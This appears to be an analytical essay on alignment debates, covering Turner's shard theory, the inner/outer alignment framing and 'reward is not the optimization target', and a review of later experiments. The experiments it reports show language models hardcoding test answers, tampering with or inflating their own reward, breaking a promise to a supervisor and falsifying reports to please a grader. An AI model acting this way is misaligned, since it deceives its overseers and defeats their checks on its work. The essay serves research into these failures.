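Christiano's plan, taken at its word, is the one that Turner set out to attack. Turner asked why the system must do no optimization beyond the stated objective, when it could value many things at once. But Christiano read a draft of the essay and corrected him about the reward. It doesn't have to capture exactly how good an action is for humans. It could, for example, correlate with this in the states that the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent can't predict where the two differ. If $R$ is the reward for an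 action and $U$ is how good the action is for humans, one way to write the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,R - U \mid \text{what the agent knows}\,] = 0$$

for every action that the agent can take. An agent that maximizes expected reward will then choose the same actions as one that maximizes what is good for humans.

For example, suppose plan A produces 100 diamonds, plan B produces 90, and the grader overrates or underrates each plan by 20 at random. An agent that can't tell which way the errors go expects scores of 100 and 90 and chooses A. If it learns that the same grader underrates A and overrates B, it expects 80 and 110 and chooses B. Christiano's correction therefore removes the requirement for an exact reward, but the designers' task still gets harder as the agent gets better at predicting the grader's errors. Turner reported the correction in a footnote.

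The argument about caring for grades doesn't apply to Ziegler's guarantees, because an AI could satisfy them whatever it cared about. Turner objected to the word "every". He suspected that even Gandhi would go on a killing spree in some situation, and thought that a kind AI would keep itself out of situations that would make it dangerous. He also worried that demanding good behaviour everywhere could do harm. For example, trainers might trick a kind AI into believing that someone is dying outside the lab and will be dead before it can get permission to leave. The AI leaves to help, the trainers penalize it, and it becomes less likely to help dying people. Turner offered this as an intuition about hidden downsides, not as a case against such training.

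Christiano had given a reason to want something close to Ziegler's second guarantee. A system could behave well in testing and still decide to start killing people once in every quadrillion decisions. If deployed copies together made a quadrillion independent decisions, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 63%. A kind AI can avoid dangers it foresees, but it may not foresee a rare fault in its own thinking.

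### How much did Turner mean to reject?

Turner wrote in the December essay that any approach that aims to align an agent to a robust grading scheme is "doomed". He said he was not criticizing every division into outer and inner alignment equally. He was happy for engineers to reward a chess program for winning without asking what each reward would teach it, because a program can check exactly who has won.

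Turner still wanted researchers to give up the terms. In the essay's imagined debate, the defender of outer alignment suggests using that term for the question of which values an AI should have. Turner agrees that the question matters but wants a different name for it. His case against the terminology is therefore broader than his case against robust grading, and it rests mostly on his experience that the terms confuse people.

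Turner's July essay included a sentence about "only an inner alignment problem", which he later reworded. Under the 2019 definition, that sentence would mean that the only problem is making a model pursue its reward function, which Turner thought nobody should try to do. He presumably meant the problem of getting good values into the network.

Hubinger's complaint about the terms was close to Turner's but narrower. He objected that using them means assuming there is one right way to build an aligned model, a flaw he called "our biggest mistake". Someone can accept this objection and still think that method might work, whereas Turner thought it was hopeless.

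### Rewards in new situations

One commenter on the December essay doubted that Turner could do without robustness. Training constantly presents the reward function with situations that were not in the earlier data. The reward function might safely get freakish inputs wrong, such as a sequence of flashing lights that makes people want to kick puppies, but other new inputs are ordinary consequences of how the world works. The commenter thought that if the AI hides a diamond from the evaluation system and so gets no reward for being near it, the update will teach the AI the wrong lesson.

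Turner disagreed, and asked which difficult situations would need the right reward for the AI to end up caring about diamonds. The commenter answered that many concepts lie close to "diamond". Mistakes such as showing the AI cubic zirconia could shift its values from one concept to the next by small steps, much as people's political views drift with the culture around them. Turner replied that even if this were true, he would have escaped the hardest demand, because he would no longer face an AI looking for the reward function's worst mistakes. Only the rewards the AI actually receives can change it. He also doubted that a more robust reward function was the natural remedy, since designers might build one and the AI could still end up with the wrong values.

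The two were discussing very different amounts of robustness. In the diamond story, the trainers give at most about a thousand early labels, and getting those right is much easier than grading every plan a superintelligence could invent. But the AI's actions help determine which situations come up in training. Once it has stumbled on a way to exploit a mistake and been rewarded for it, that reward changes the AI too. Turner's reply is therefore most convincing early in training, before the AI is good enough to find many mistakes, which is also when he thought rewards mattered most.

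### Hubinger's later usage

In November 2025, Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* still used both terms but described them differently. Outer alignment was now "the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than you are", which requires a way to tell whether a system's work is good when it is too complex for people to understand. Inner alignment was the problem of ensuring that models don't generalize in misaligned ways or, as he also put it, that they behave well for the right reasons and so can be trusted in situations that people can't check. Neither description mentions a mesa-optimizer or requires the model to pursue its reward function.

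Turner's argument about grades doesn't count against this usage, and even supports part of it. A model that behaved well only because it wanted high grades would be an inner alignment success under Christiano's two-step plan, but presumably a failure under Hubinger's new gloss, because wanting high grades is the wrong reason to behave well.

Hubinger and Turner still appear to differ about oversight. Hubinger thought that people could check the work of 2025 models by reading transcripts, and that the hard part of outer alignment would come when they no longer could. Turner had argued in 2022 that rewards hardly matter by that stage, since a superintelligent AI that didn't want an update could prevent it, and one that wanted an update could set the reward itself. But people would also need to judge such a system's work to decide whether to rely on it, even if they never used those judgments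 to train it.

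## How well did each side restate the other in practice?

The clearest success is the gold-coin dialogue in an appendix to *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. In it, Turner imagines discussing Hubinger's loose definition with him. Under that definition, a model should have the goal that its reward function describes. Turner says Hubinger endorsed the dialogue, so it counts as *accepted*.

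### The gold-coin dialogue

Turner starts by suggesting that the definition only requires the reward function to give rewards during training that correlate closely with getting gold coins, and doesn't require it to grade the agent correctly in every situation or be safe to maximize.

Turner then describes a robot that learns to get through mazes, each with a gold coin at the end. He watches through one-way glass and presses the reward button when the robot seems to have reached the coin by solving the maze. Suppose this happens to produce a smart robot that cares about gold coins and ignores silver coins and yellow objects. The button presses fit "touch a metal disc" just as well as "touch a gold coin." Turner says this doesn't matter, because the designers wanted a certain kind of robot and they got it. His model of Hubinger answers, "Yup, basically."

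Turner next points out that a robot could fool him by replacing the window with a screen that shows it touching gold when it is touching a silver coin. He argues that this loophole is harmless if the robot cares about gold coins, because nobody is asking it to maximize button presses.

Turner imagines Hubinger accepting this only as a point about the definition. In practice, this imagined Hubinger expects designers to need more reward data to rule out silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception during training. He cites the AI that learned to hold a grabber in front of a ball, an example Wentworth had also used against the diamond story. Turner replies, without elaborating, that they disagree about that incident for separate reasons.

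More data would help with silver coins but not necessarily with the screen. Suppose the designers add a silver coin to one maze in ten, and the robot, which goes for any metal disc, takes the silver coin in half of those mazes. It then misses the reward in 5% of all mazes, so training has an error to correct. But a robot that uses the screen gets its reward in every maze, however many the designers add, unless someone checks behind the glass. So the two men agree about what the definition requires and disagree about how likely ordinary rewards are to produce a robot that cares about gold.

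Turner concedes that this version of outer alignment is compatible with some shard theory stories, but objects that if designers must choose rewards that look like a description of the goal, they can't choose them for their effect on the robot. They would have to control the result in other ways, such as a bias towards simple or fast networks. The dialogue ends before his model of Hubinger can reply, but an earlier part contains a possible answer, which is that designers who reward only gold can still choose which mazes to use. Hubinger endorsed the dialogue as a picture of his own view, but that doesn't mean he accepts Turner's complaint.

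### The composite opponent

The main text of the same essay has a longer dialogue, in which "A-Outer", Turner's model of "an outer alignment enjoyer", speaks eighteen times, compared with twice for the model of Hubinger. Hubinger, Christiano and Shah all gave Turner feedback on the essay, but there is no record that they or anyone else agreed that A-Outer spoke for them. Turner introduced the dialogue by admitting that he didn't fully understand what other people were trying to do.

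A-Outer makes some good points. He observes that designers control a reward function much better than they control the values an AI learns, and Turner agrees. He also complains that Turner dwells on the failures of robust grading and ignores failed attempts to understand how training shapes a network. Turner grants that researchers probably won't have a precise theory of this in time.

Turner doesn't let A-Outer retreat to a moderate position. When A-Outer says that some objectives are harder to game than others, Turner replies that these differences disappear under strong optimization, and asks whether A-Outer isn't supposed to be defending that paradigm. The model of Hubinger, by contrast, can say that a fully robust reward isn't technically required but that designers should worry about loopholes anyway.

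A-Outer also proposes looking for a utility function over whole histories of the universe that would be safe to maximize. The function might, for example, penalize an AI for gaining more than a certain amount of power for over a year. Turner objects that this is no longer outer alignment of a reward function. He compares the approach to examining every physically possible version of tonight's hike to find where one might trip.

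Turner says in the essay that he once had a similar hope and thought he could specify a safe utility function by penalizing power-seeking. A-Outer boasts of having proved a theorem about reward functions, and Turner answers by calling it "that theorem we were so proud of". A-Outer therefore partly represents Turner's own earlier views. This is some evidence that a real person once held them, but Turner's memory of a position he has abandoned doesn't show that its current defenders would accept his account of it.

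The dialogue as a whole can't be given a mark, because nobody has claimed the position. One of its lines can, because Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC) made nearly the same argument seventeen days later. A-Outer suggests improving the grader along with the agent, which Turner rejects because the grader would still have to handle every plan. Chan thought it might be enough to have an overseer that is smarter than the agent and stays ahead as the agent improves. He also said the outer alignment frame makes it easier to aim for good *average* performance from schemes such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a judge. A-Outer's line is therefore *accepted with amendment*. The amendment matters because Turner's reply is much stronger against a demand for perfect grading than against a demand for good average performance.

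### Opponents restate shard theory

Neither Hubinger nor his 2019 co-authors restated shard theory in anything comparable to the gold-coin dialogue. Van Merwijk came closest when he wrote out Turner's position on reward beside his own, but neither statement was about shards.

The fullest attempt by an opponent to restate shard theory is in Soares's *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*. Soares said he was only briefly gesturing at his own beliefs, so he wasn't trying to pass as a shard theorist. He summarized the plan for making an AI care about diamonds as training it around diamonds, doing some reward shaping, and hoping that at least some care about diamonds "makes it across the gap".

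The first two parts of this summary fit Turner's curriculum. The word "hoping" leaves out his argument that an AI that already cares about diamonds will avoid changes that would make it care less about them. Turner also took the summary to imply that he had nothing new to offer. He replied that he wasn't proposing an awesome new alignment technique: "I'm instead proposing that we don't need one." The summary counts as *accepted with amendment*.

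Soares said that Turner's section on reflection amounted to the AI becoming able to tell that it has shards. Turner rejected this summary, replying that the relevant argument was in the next two sections, which describe how the agent prevents its values from drifting and how it reaches the values handshake. He quoted a passage from them. Soares's summary had not mentioned either section.

A reader who wasn't a fan of shard theory praised Soares's post for capturing many of his own objections to it. His approval shows that Soares stated the critics' view well. By Caplan's rule, though, shard theorists have to judge whether Soares described their theory correctly.

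Turner restated Soares more carefully than Soares had restated him. He wrote "I understand you to predict" before the claim that an AI with a strong diamond shard would still adopt a utility function that doesn't lead to real diamonds, then asked why. This is close to what Soares had written, so it counts as *accepted* by comparison with his text. The words "I understand you to predict" also made it easy for Soares to correct Turner, who used them again in the argument about selection under Chan's post.

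Two less prominent attempts to restate Turner went well. In one, a commenter on his July essay on reward described how a trained agent could pass up actions it knew would earn high reward, and so never come to want to game human approval. Turner approved the description with minor edits, so it counts as *accepted*. The commenter cautioned that it wasn't Turner's reason for thinking everything would be fine, nor necessarily the commenter's own view.

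The other attempt came from a critic who had doubted that a shard theory plan would be much easier than solving inner and outer alignment. Turner disagreed strongly. The critic then described Turner's view as being that outer/inner alignment is "a broken frame with mismatched type signatures", meaning that it treats rewards and goals as the same type of thing. This matches what Turner had published, so it is *accepted* by comparison. The critic kept the original doubt but limited it to the case where inner and outer alignment is "as valid as Evan thinks it is", so the two would first have to settle how valid that frame is.

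One sympathetic reviewer of the December essay got Turner's conclusion wrong. He agreed that robust grading is extremely hard and that loss functions shape networks without setting their goals. But he couldn't see why Turner thought this made alignment easier, since it seemed to leave designers with even less control. Turner had written that alignment still seemed difficult to him, but that one set of reasons for expecting failure no longer applied. The reviewer's version is *accepted with amendment*, and his worry about control is still reasonable.

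### Chan's nine theses

Chan's "Shard Theory in Nine Theses" is the most systematic restatement by an outsider. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting the shard theorists in a few places because he wasn't one of them. Before publishing, he had several conversations with Turner and got substantial feedback from Foster. He explained all nine theses before giving his own opinion of them, so readers can tell which claims are his. He also mentioned what the shard theorists disagreed with each other about, such as whether the brain's reward circuitry can depend on its model of the world.

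Chan's first three theses are that agents are made up of shards, that most shards aim at things in the agent's model of the world rather than at raw sensations, and that active shards influence a planner in ways that have worked for them before. In his example, a baby's juice shard brings up a memory of drinking juice because doing so has led to plans that ended in juice. The shard has no special tendency to draw the planner's attention to a juice pouch if it has never done so before. These theses count as *accepted*, based on a comparison with what Pope and Turner had published.

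The fifth thesis, "Agentic shards will seize power", needs a change. Chan's argument is that a shard that pursues its goal in all contexts can steer the agent away from situations that would activate and strengthen its rivals. A shard for being healthy, for example, might keep someone away from the sweet shop. He gives a toy model in which the agent follows each shard's advice with a probability that depends on the shard's score. With one strategic shard scoring $a$ and one simple shard scoring $b$, the probability of following the simple one is

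$$\frac{e^b}{e^a + e^b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a-b}}.$$

This is 50% when the scores are equal, but only 0.7% when the strategic shard is 5 points ahead. But in Turner's account, shards often trade with one another, and a weaker shard can keep a share in the final compromise. Chan allowed for this in his closing opinions, saying that shards might merge and reconcile instead of seizing power. Turner would probably want that possibility in the thesis itself, so the verdict is *accepted with amendment*.

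Chan's eighth thesis is that "goal misgeneralization" isn't a problem for alignment. Taken alone, this heading would make Turner sound complacent, though he worried that the diamond shard might not form properly. Chan's explanation is closer to Turner's view, since he writes that someone who understood how shards form wouldn't need to treat inner alignment as a distinct problem. But Chan adds that inner and outer misalignment can "cancel out", which treats the reward function as a goal the agent has missed. Turner had said he no longer thought in those terms. The thesis is *accepted with amendment*.

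Soares offered Chan a $3,000 prize for the summary's value as a distillation, but as an opponent he couldn't accept it on behalf of shard theorists. Turner wrote a long reply, mainly about Chan's own argument from selection rather than his account of the theory.

The corrections came from people whose views Chan had used for comparison. He had written that subagent models, which describe a mind as a group of smaller agents, treat every part as a fairly rational agent. One of these people, who had written a series on subagents, replied that his subagents could be inactive most of the time and that some mostly carried out learned habits. He had also described subagents competing by sending bids to a selection mechanism. Chan admitted that he should have read this work first. Chan still thought it odd to call a habit an agent, and the other writer said he had gradually moved towards words like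 "parts" for that reason.

Chan also contrasted shard theory with Steven Byrnes's model of the brain. He said only shard theory limits the brain's hardwired parts to rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli. Byrnes called the contrast confused, because he more or less endorsed that limit himself. Chan was careful, but he restated shard theory better than the views of Byrnes and the writer on subagents. His acknowledgements mention conversations with shard theorists but not with the other two.

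### Lang's separate claims

In January 2023 Leon Lang, a participant in a training programme for alignment researchers, divided shard theory into separate claims and stated how much he agreed with each. He had noticed people asking whether they believed shard theory, and thought it better to judge the claims one by one. Turner gave him feedback on an early version. Lang put off reading Chan's summary so that his own would be independent.

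One of the claims Lang attributed to Turner was that reinforcement learning "creates actors, not graders". Lang objected that some AI systems, and perhaps the brain, choose actions by scoring them. A commenter explained that Turner's warning was only about agents that care about their grades. A chess program, for example, may score its moves while planning to attack the queen, without planning to influence the score. Lang replied that he had misunderstood the claim and basically agreed with the corrected version. His original statement is *rejected* as an account of Turner's view.

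Another claim was about whether advanced AIs will choose actions mainly for their outcomes. Lang said his statement of it was very vague because, according to Turner, the shard theorists had not yet published exactly what they believed. Without an exact published position to compare it with, his restatement can't be judged for accuracy.

### A dialogue among shard theorists

Lang, Pope and Grietzer published "A Short Dialogue on the Meaning of Reward Functions" at Turner's encouragement. All three took part in the programme's work on shard theory, so the dialogue tests how well people on the same side restate each other's views. Lang plays devil's advocate and suggests that the reward might not matter at all. He imagines an agent rewarded for winning a partly cooperative board game in which people cooperate only with agents that are nice to them. The reward function has no term for niceness,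 but training strengthens it anyway.

Peli Grietzer paraphrases this as the claim that the reward function and the environment together determine the schedule of reinforcement, and that the schedule is what matters. Pope changes Lang's wording more sharply. He says that the *labels* people give a reward function don't matter. Let $W(\tau)$ be 1 if the agent wins in episode $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and let $N(\tau)$ be 1 if it is nice and 0 otherwise. Someone could reward winning, or reward winning *and* being nice:

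$$R_1(\tau) = W(\tau), \qquad R_2(\tau) = W(\tau)\,N(\tau).$$

If the agent can win only by being nice, then $R_1 = R_2$ in every episode, and training makes the same changes to the network under either reward function. Pope concludes that the question of which reward is "about" niceness has no physical answer. The two functions would give different rewards if the agent found a nasty way to win.

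Pope accepts Grietzer's paraphrase but adds that the agent's exploration also matters, so the paraphrase is *accepted with amendment*. Lang's paraphrase is also accepted with amendment, with "reward" changed to "labels".

Lang also raises the other side's objection that a smart agent might be nice only to win games, then turn on people once it has enough power. He calls this a version of deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues would want to add that a deceptively aligned agent is protecting its objective from training, whereas Lang's agent might simply find niceness useful. Judged against the 2019 paper, his statement is *accepted with amendment*.

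### Filan's question to Pope

Daniel Filan introduced his June 2023 AXRP interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". The second description is recognizably shard theory, but Turner might object to "mishmash" because active shards bargain over a single plan, so it counts as *accepted with amendment*.

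The first description fits the other side less well. Neither *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) nor Soares committed to it, so it is *rejected* as a summary of what either predicted. Filan was introducing an episode and didn't attribute the description to anyone. His question also makes the two outcomes look like alternatives, whereas Turner thought the second might develop into the first.

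### Can the sides be ranked?

The record is too lopsided to rank how well the two sides restated each other. Turner wanted to persuade people to give up an established vocabulary, so he had to describe how they used it. Hubinger had no similar need to describe shards. Nobody seems to have asked him to write a counterpart to the gold-coin dialogue, and not having written one doesn't show that he couldn't have.

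Critics of shard theory also had less to work from. Chan could find no precise definition of a shard, while users of the older framing could point to a long paper with definitions. Turner later said he had got stuck and burned out before he could get past introductory material, and had felt "gaslit" by people who told him that everyone already knew his point but didn't seem to understand it themselves.

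A concrete case helped in the gold-coin dialogue, because the fake window forced Turner to separate what Hubinger's definition required from what Hubinger would do in practice. Restating a named person's view also helped, because Hubinger could confirm or correct the restatement, which nobody could do for A-Outer. But Soares also had a named target and a concrete story, and he still left out the part of Turner's argument that answered him.

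Soares seems not to have checked his summary with Turner before publishing it. In contrast, Hubinger saw the gold-coin dialogue, Turner edited the commenter's story, and Chan talked to the people whose theory he was describing. Christiano also corrected Turner's account of Christiano's plan after reading a draft. These are only a handful of cases, and writers who ask for corrections may be more careful to begin with.

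A restatement is harder to use as a test of understanding if the holder of the view had a chance to correct it. Their approval shows that the final wording is right, but not that the writer could have produced it alone. Turner doesn't say whether Hubinger asked for any changes to the gold-coin dialogue.

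## What has later evidence settled?

Most experiments since 2022 bear on whether reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue reward, one of the disagreements that remain once each side's view is stated fairly. Nearly all of these experiments use language models, whereas Turner mostly pictured a robot and a button when he made his prediction.

### A second misreading

By 2025, people who used language models to write code had often caught them cheating. A model asked to write a function might just hardcode the answers needed to pass the tests. Researchers called this reward hacking, and people began asking Turner whether it showed that reward is the optimization target after all.

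Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, answered in December 2025 that it did not. He traced the confusion to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking covers both reward optimization and specification gaming. In reward optimization, an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. In specification gaming, it gets a high score through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding. Turner thought almost everything people had observed was specification gaming, but his 2022 essay was about reward optimization.

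Turner had nearly made the same mistake, and had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong. As evidence of what he originally meant, he pointed to his argument with Wentworth over whether the AI in the diamond story would exploit its trainers' mistakes. He is well known for citing his own essay on reward, but he didn't cite it there.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is partly to blame, though, because it defines a reward optimizer as any agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose one of the tests is wrong, so that a correct function fails it and a hardcoded one passes. A model that reliably hardcodes in this situation seems to fit the definition. Turner's 2025 criteria exclude it by also requiring that the system try to influence the reward signal itself.

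People who replied to Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) disagreed about whether the distinction between reward hacking and optimizing for reward matters. One often said that reinforcement learning makes an AI "want to get reward", meaning only that the AI does whatever would make an untampered reward function give a higher number. He couldn't see how his plans should change if the AI also wanted to overwrite the number. Another answered that developers who expected a true reward optimizer would worry less about inner alignment and more about protecting the reward function.

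A third described a model that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The best answer in the thread to whether this was specification gaming or tampering was to draw the chain of causes from the world to the reward and ask where the AI intervenes. On that approach, the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so the model was gaming the specification. The commenter who proposed this expected some cases to remain unclear.

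Both views allow for specification gaming, so examples of it can't show which view is right. In the 2019 vocabulary, tests that reward hardcoding are an outer alignment failure. On Turner's account, the reward strengthens whatever led the model to hardcode. A model can also learn to cheat by imitation. *Countdown-Code* describes an environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical problem or alter the program that checks its answer, so researchers can count exactly how often it cheats. Open-weight models learned to cheat from fine-tuning on other models' solutions when as little as 1% of those solutions were cheats. Cheating alone therefore doesn't show that a model's goal is reward.

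### What Turner withdrew

Turner stood by all three of his claims about reward, but he withdrew one argument for the third, the prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue reward. The withdrawn argument was that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before the agent knew what reward was. But a language model has learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The coin robot would be in a similar position if it already had the feature "this earns reward" when it grabbed its first coin.

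Christiano had raised this difficulty in 2022, and Turner had acknowledged then that he hadn't analysed it. Turner now gave two more reasons why he thought reward optimization was more likely than he had before. Models may learn from their training text that intelligent AIs always pursue reward, and then act that way themselves. It also seemed easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, even just by telling it to.

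He still predicted that reinforcement learning would not turn a system into a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he said what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- It chooses more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in diverse contexts.
- It does so because of standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of how to.
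- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

His second prediction is about the cause of the behaviour. To refute it, someone would also have to show that the behaviour doesn't come from stereotypes about AI. They could repeat the result with a model that had never read about AI or had its stereotypes reliably removed, or show through credible analysis that reinforcement learning alone was responsible.

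These criteria are much clearer than anything the two sides had in 2022. The third condition could still be hard to apply, because a model that hardcodes answers and hides this from its grader is arguably deceiving the process that assigns reward.

### Rare tampering and easy tampering

Turner's main evidence for his prediction was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study whose authors included Hubinger. Turner says the researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function, and that it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He thought this was exactly what his essay had predicted.

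These models rarely tampered, and that would still be true if the count were several times higher, but the result is much weaker evidence of why. A model that doesn't care about reward will leave the reward function alone, but so will one that cares and never thinks of editing it, or one that expects someone to notice. Turner himself pointed out that tampering is only one form of reward optimization. An agent could choose every action to get reward without ever touching the reward function, and he knew of no reliable way to test for that.

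Nobody in the 2022 exchange had predicted frequent tampering from a model of this kind, so the low rate doesn't favor either side. Turner used the study to show that tampering is rare, while Apollo Research and OpenAI later cited it to support the warning that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process.

Tampering looks very different when it takes a single step. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), the model writes an answer and grades it from 0 to 1, and that grade is its reward. If the answer is really worth 0.6, the model gets 0.6 for grading honestly but can get 1 by writing 1. In the experiments, models did inflate their grades.

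A model can learn this behaviour without wanting reward, although it sounds like what Turner predicted wouldn't happen. Each time the model happens to write a high grade, it gets a high reward, and the update makes high grades more likely. The coin robot could learn this. Inflating the grade also doesn't make the model do worse on the task, so it never has to choose between the two. Together with the Anthropic study, the result fits Turner's example of the StarCraft glitch, in which training reinforces an exploit only if the agent comes across it.

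### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI came closer to measuring motives. They asked how a model's behaviour would change if it believed that its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewarded different behaviour.

Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because capable models may recognize that they are being tested. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. These documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on that information.

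In early trials they changed beliefs about one party at a time, and this failed. A model that learned that EU law preferred a certain coding style would conclude that OpenAI's leadership must prefer it too. They therefore gave each model two opposing beliefs, for example that the grader rewards style $f$ while users prefer the alternative. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses style $f$, and $R_2$ is how often the second does, the measure is

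$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model follows the grader. The logarithms keep the measure from levelling off when a style is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trying to please. It partly failed for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

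They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against users, leadership and EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the others, such as users and leadership, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on short Python problems and mixed on some of the longer tasks.

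The most striking result comes from an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish its coding task without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those beliefs were reversed. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In the formula, $\Delta$ rises from about 0.7 for the early checkpoint to about 4.2 for the late one. A second evaluation, which tempts the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

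This evidence fits Christiano and Chan's views better than Turner's. They expected training to favour systems that work out what earns reward, and this model became more sensitive to its grader as training went on. But Turner could have expected some of this too, since he gave about a 60% chance that agents would care about reward at least somewhat. He predicted that reward would not be the *main* basis for their decisions.

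The broken promise doesn't test that bet, because the model still finishes the task rather than choosing reward instead of it, and it doesn't tamper with the reward signal. One transcript comes closer: a user asks for an odd number, and the model ignores the user after seeing data suggesting that the grader rewards even ones. The researchers say they picked this transcript for effect. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42% of cases. That is well below Turner's 70%, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

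Højmark and colleagues also use "reward-seeking" more broadly than Turner uses "reward optimizer". Their term covers any model that represents its grader and uses its beliefs about the grader to guide its actions. Such a model may pursue approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and their method can't distinguish the two. The result is therefore compatible with a deceptively aligned model of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. It is also compatible with a grader-focused shard that is active mostly in coding tasks, since the researchers allow that a model may seek reward in some settings and not others.

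The evidence is also limited because the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so finding nothing in a new model would not prove that there was nothing to find.

They ran the same test on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing the files containing their tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b followed the coding style the grader was said to prefer far more than the original did. The average gap on one style rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something more general than that one way to cheat. These models probably come closest to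 meeting Turner's criteria, because they learned by reinforcement to interfere with the process that scored them. But a preference about coding style doesn't show that they would give up a task for reward.

Turner had also doubted that a network would need to represent reward at all. Højmark and colleagues cite results from Anthropic's reports on its own models that count against this view. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of graders changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model was therefore using that representation, but a model can use information about its grader without making approval its goal.

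Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and caught it using exploits to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model was clearly targeting the evaluation, but that doesn't show whether it valued a high score for its own sake.

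### Rewarding the right answer for the wrong reason

Turner's other main theme was that the result of training depends on what a network was doing when the reward came, not only on which policy scores best. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, with Turner as their mentor. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a few tests, one of which was wrong, and instructed it to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one. The model wrote a special case 28% of the time.

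The researchers then sampled ten attempts at each problem, kept only honest ones and checked the results by hand, which left 146 examples. They trained the model on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. Every final answer in the training data was honest, and the new problems came from the same source as the old ones, but the model still cheated more than it had before training. When the researchers left the instruction in during training, the model cheated less.

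The explanation seems to be the reasoning the model writes before each answer. In half of the examples the model mentioned the tests, in about a third it wrote that it would try to pass them, and in a fifth it noted that a test was wrong. In one example, it discussed working around the incorrect tests but still wrote the correct function. Training on such an example strengthens both the tendency to answer honestly and the habit of thinking about how to get past the tests.

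Training on the same examples also increased cheating in GPT-4o. It reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, but by less than training with the instruction left in. So the direction of the effect depends on how much the model cheated before training. One commenter suspected that much longer training would eventually reduce cheating in GPT-4o-mini as well.

Turner called the experiment a win for his view that reward reinforces earlier computations, and gave himself and Pope "a bunch of points". He admitted he hadn't predicted this exact result. Oliver Daniels, a commenter, replied that people had worried well before 2022 about models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. In stories about deceptive alignment, he noted, training reinforces the deceptive thinking that led to reward. He found the novelty claims frustrating because they obscured the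 more interesting question of how much the result of training depends on the path it takes.

Both sides had a point. Someone who reasoned only about which policy the training data favoured would have expected less cheating than the experiment found. But "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) didn't rely only on that reasoning. Van Merwijk had told Turner that the paper's argument about deception relied on the same picture of reinforcement as Turner's. The fairest verdict seems to be another commenter's, that Turner deserved credit mainly for a way of thinking that led someone to run the experiment.

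The experiment also tests something narrower than Turner's 2022 claim, which was about the computations inside the network. The model trains on text that includes the reasoning, so it should be expected to produce more of that reasoning. An update might make the same words more likely through different computations. Several readers suggested training on the answers alone. If cheating still rose, that would be much better evidence that training carries over something not visible in the answers. Most who guessed at the result expected the effect to disappear.

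*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a larger study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, supports the same conclusion. It found that rewarding a model for cheating can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues cite it along with a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the trainers' instructions during training permit the cheating. This makes the model less likely to treat cheating as disobedience. If a changed instruction alters what the model learns from the same rewards, the rewards alone don't determine its values. Turner's account leads one to expect this. Hubinger and colleagues could accept it too, since they had said that many objectives can produce the same behaviour in training.

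### Does varied training favour reward-seekers?

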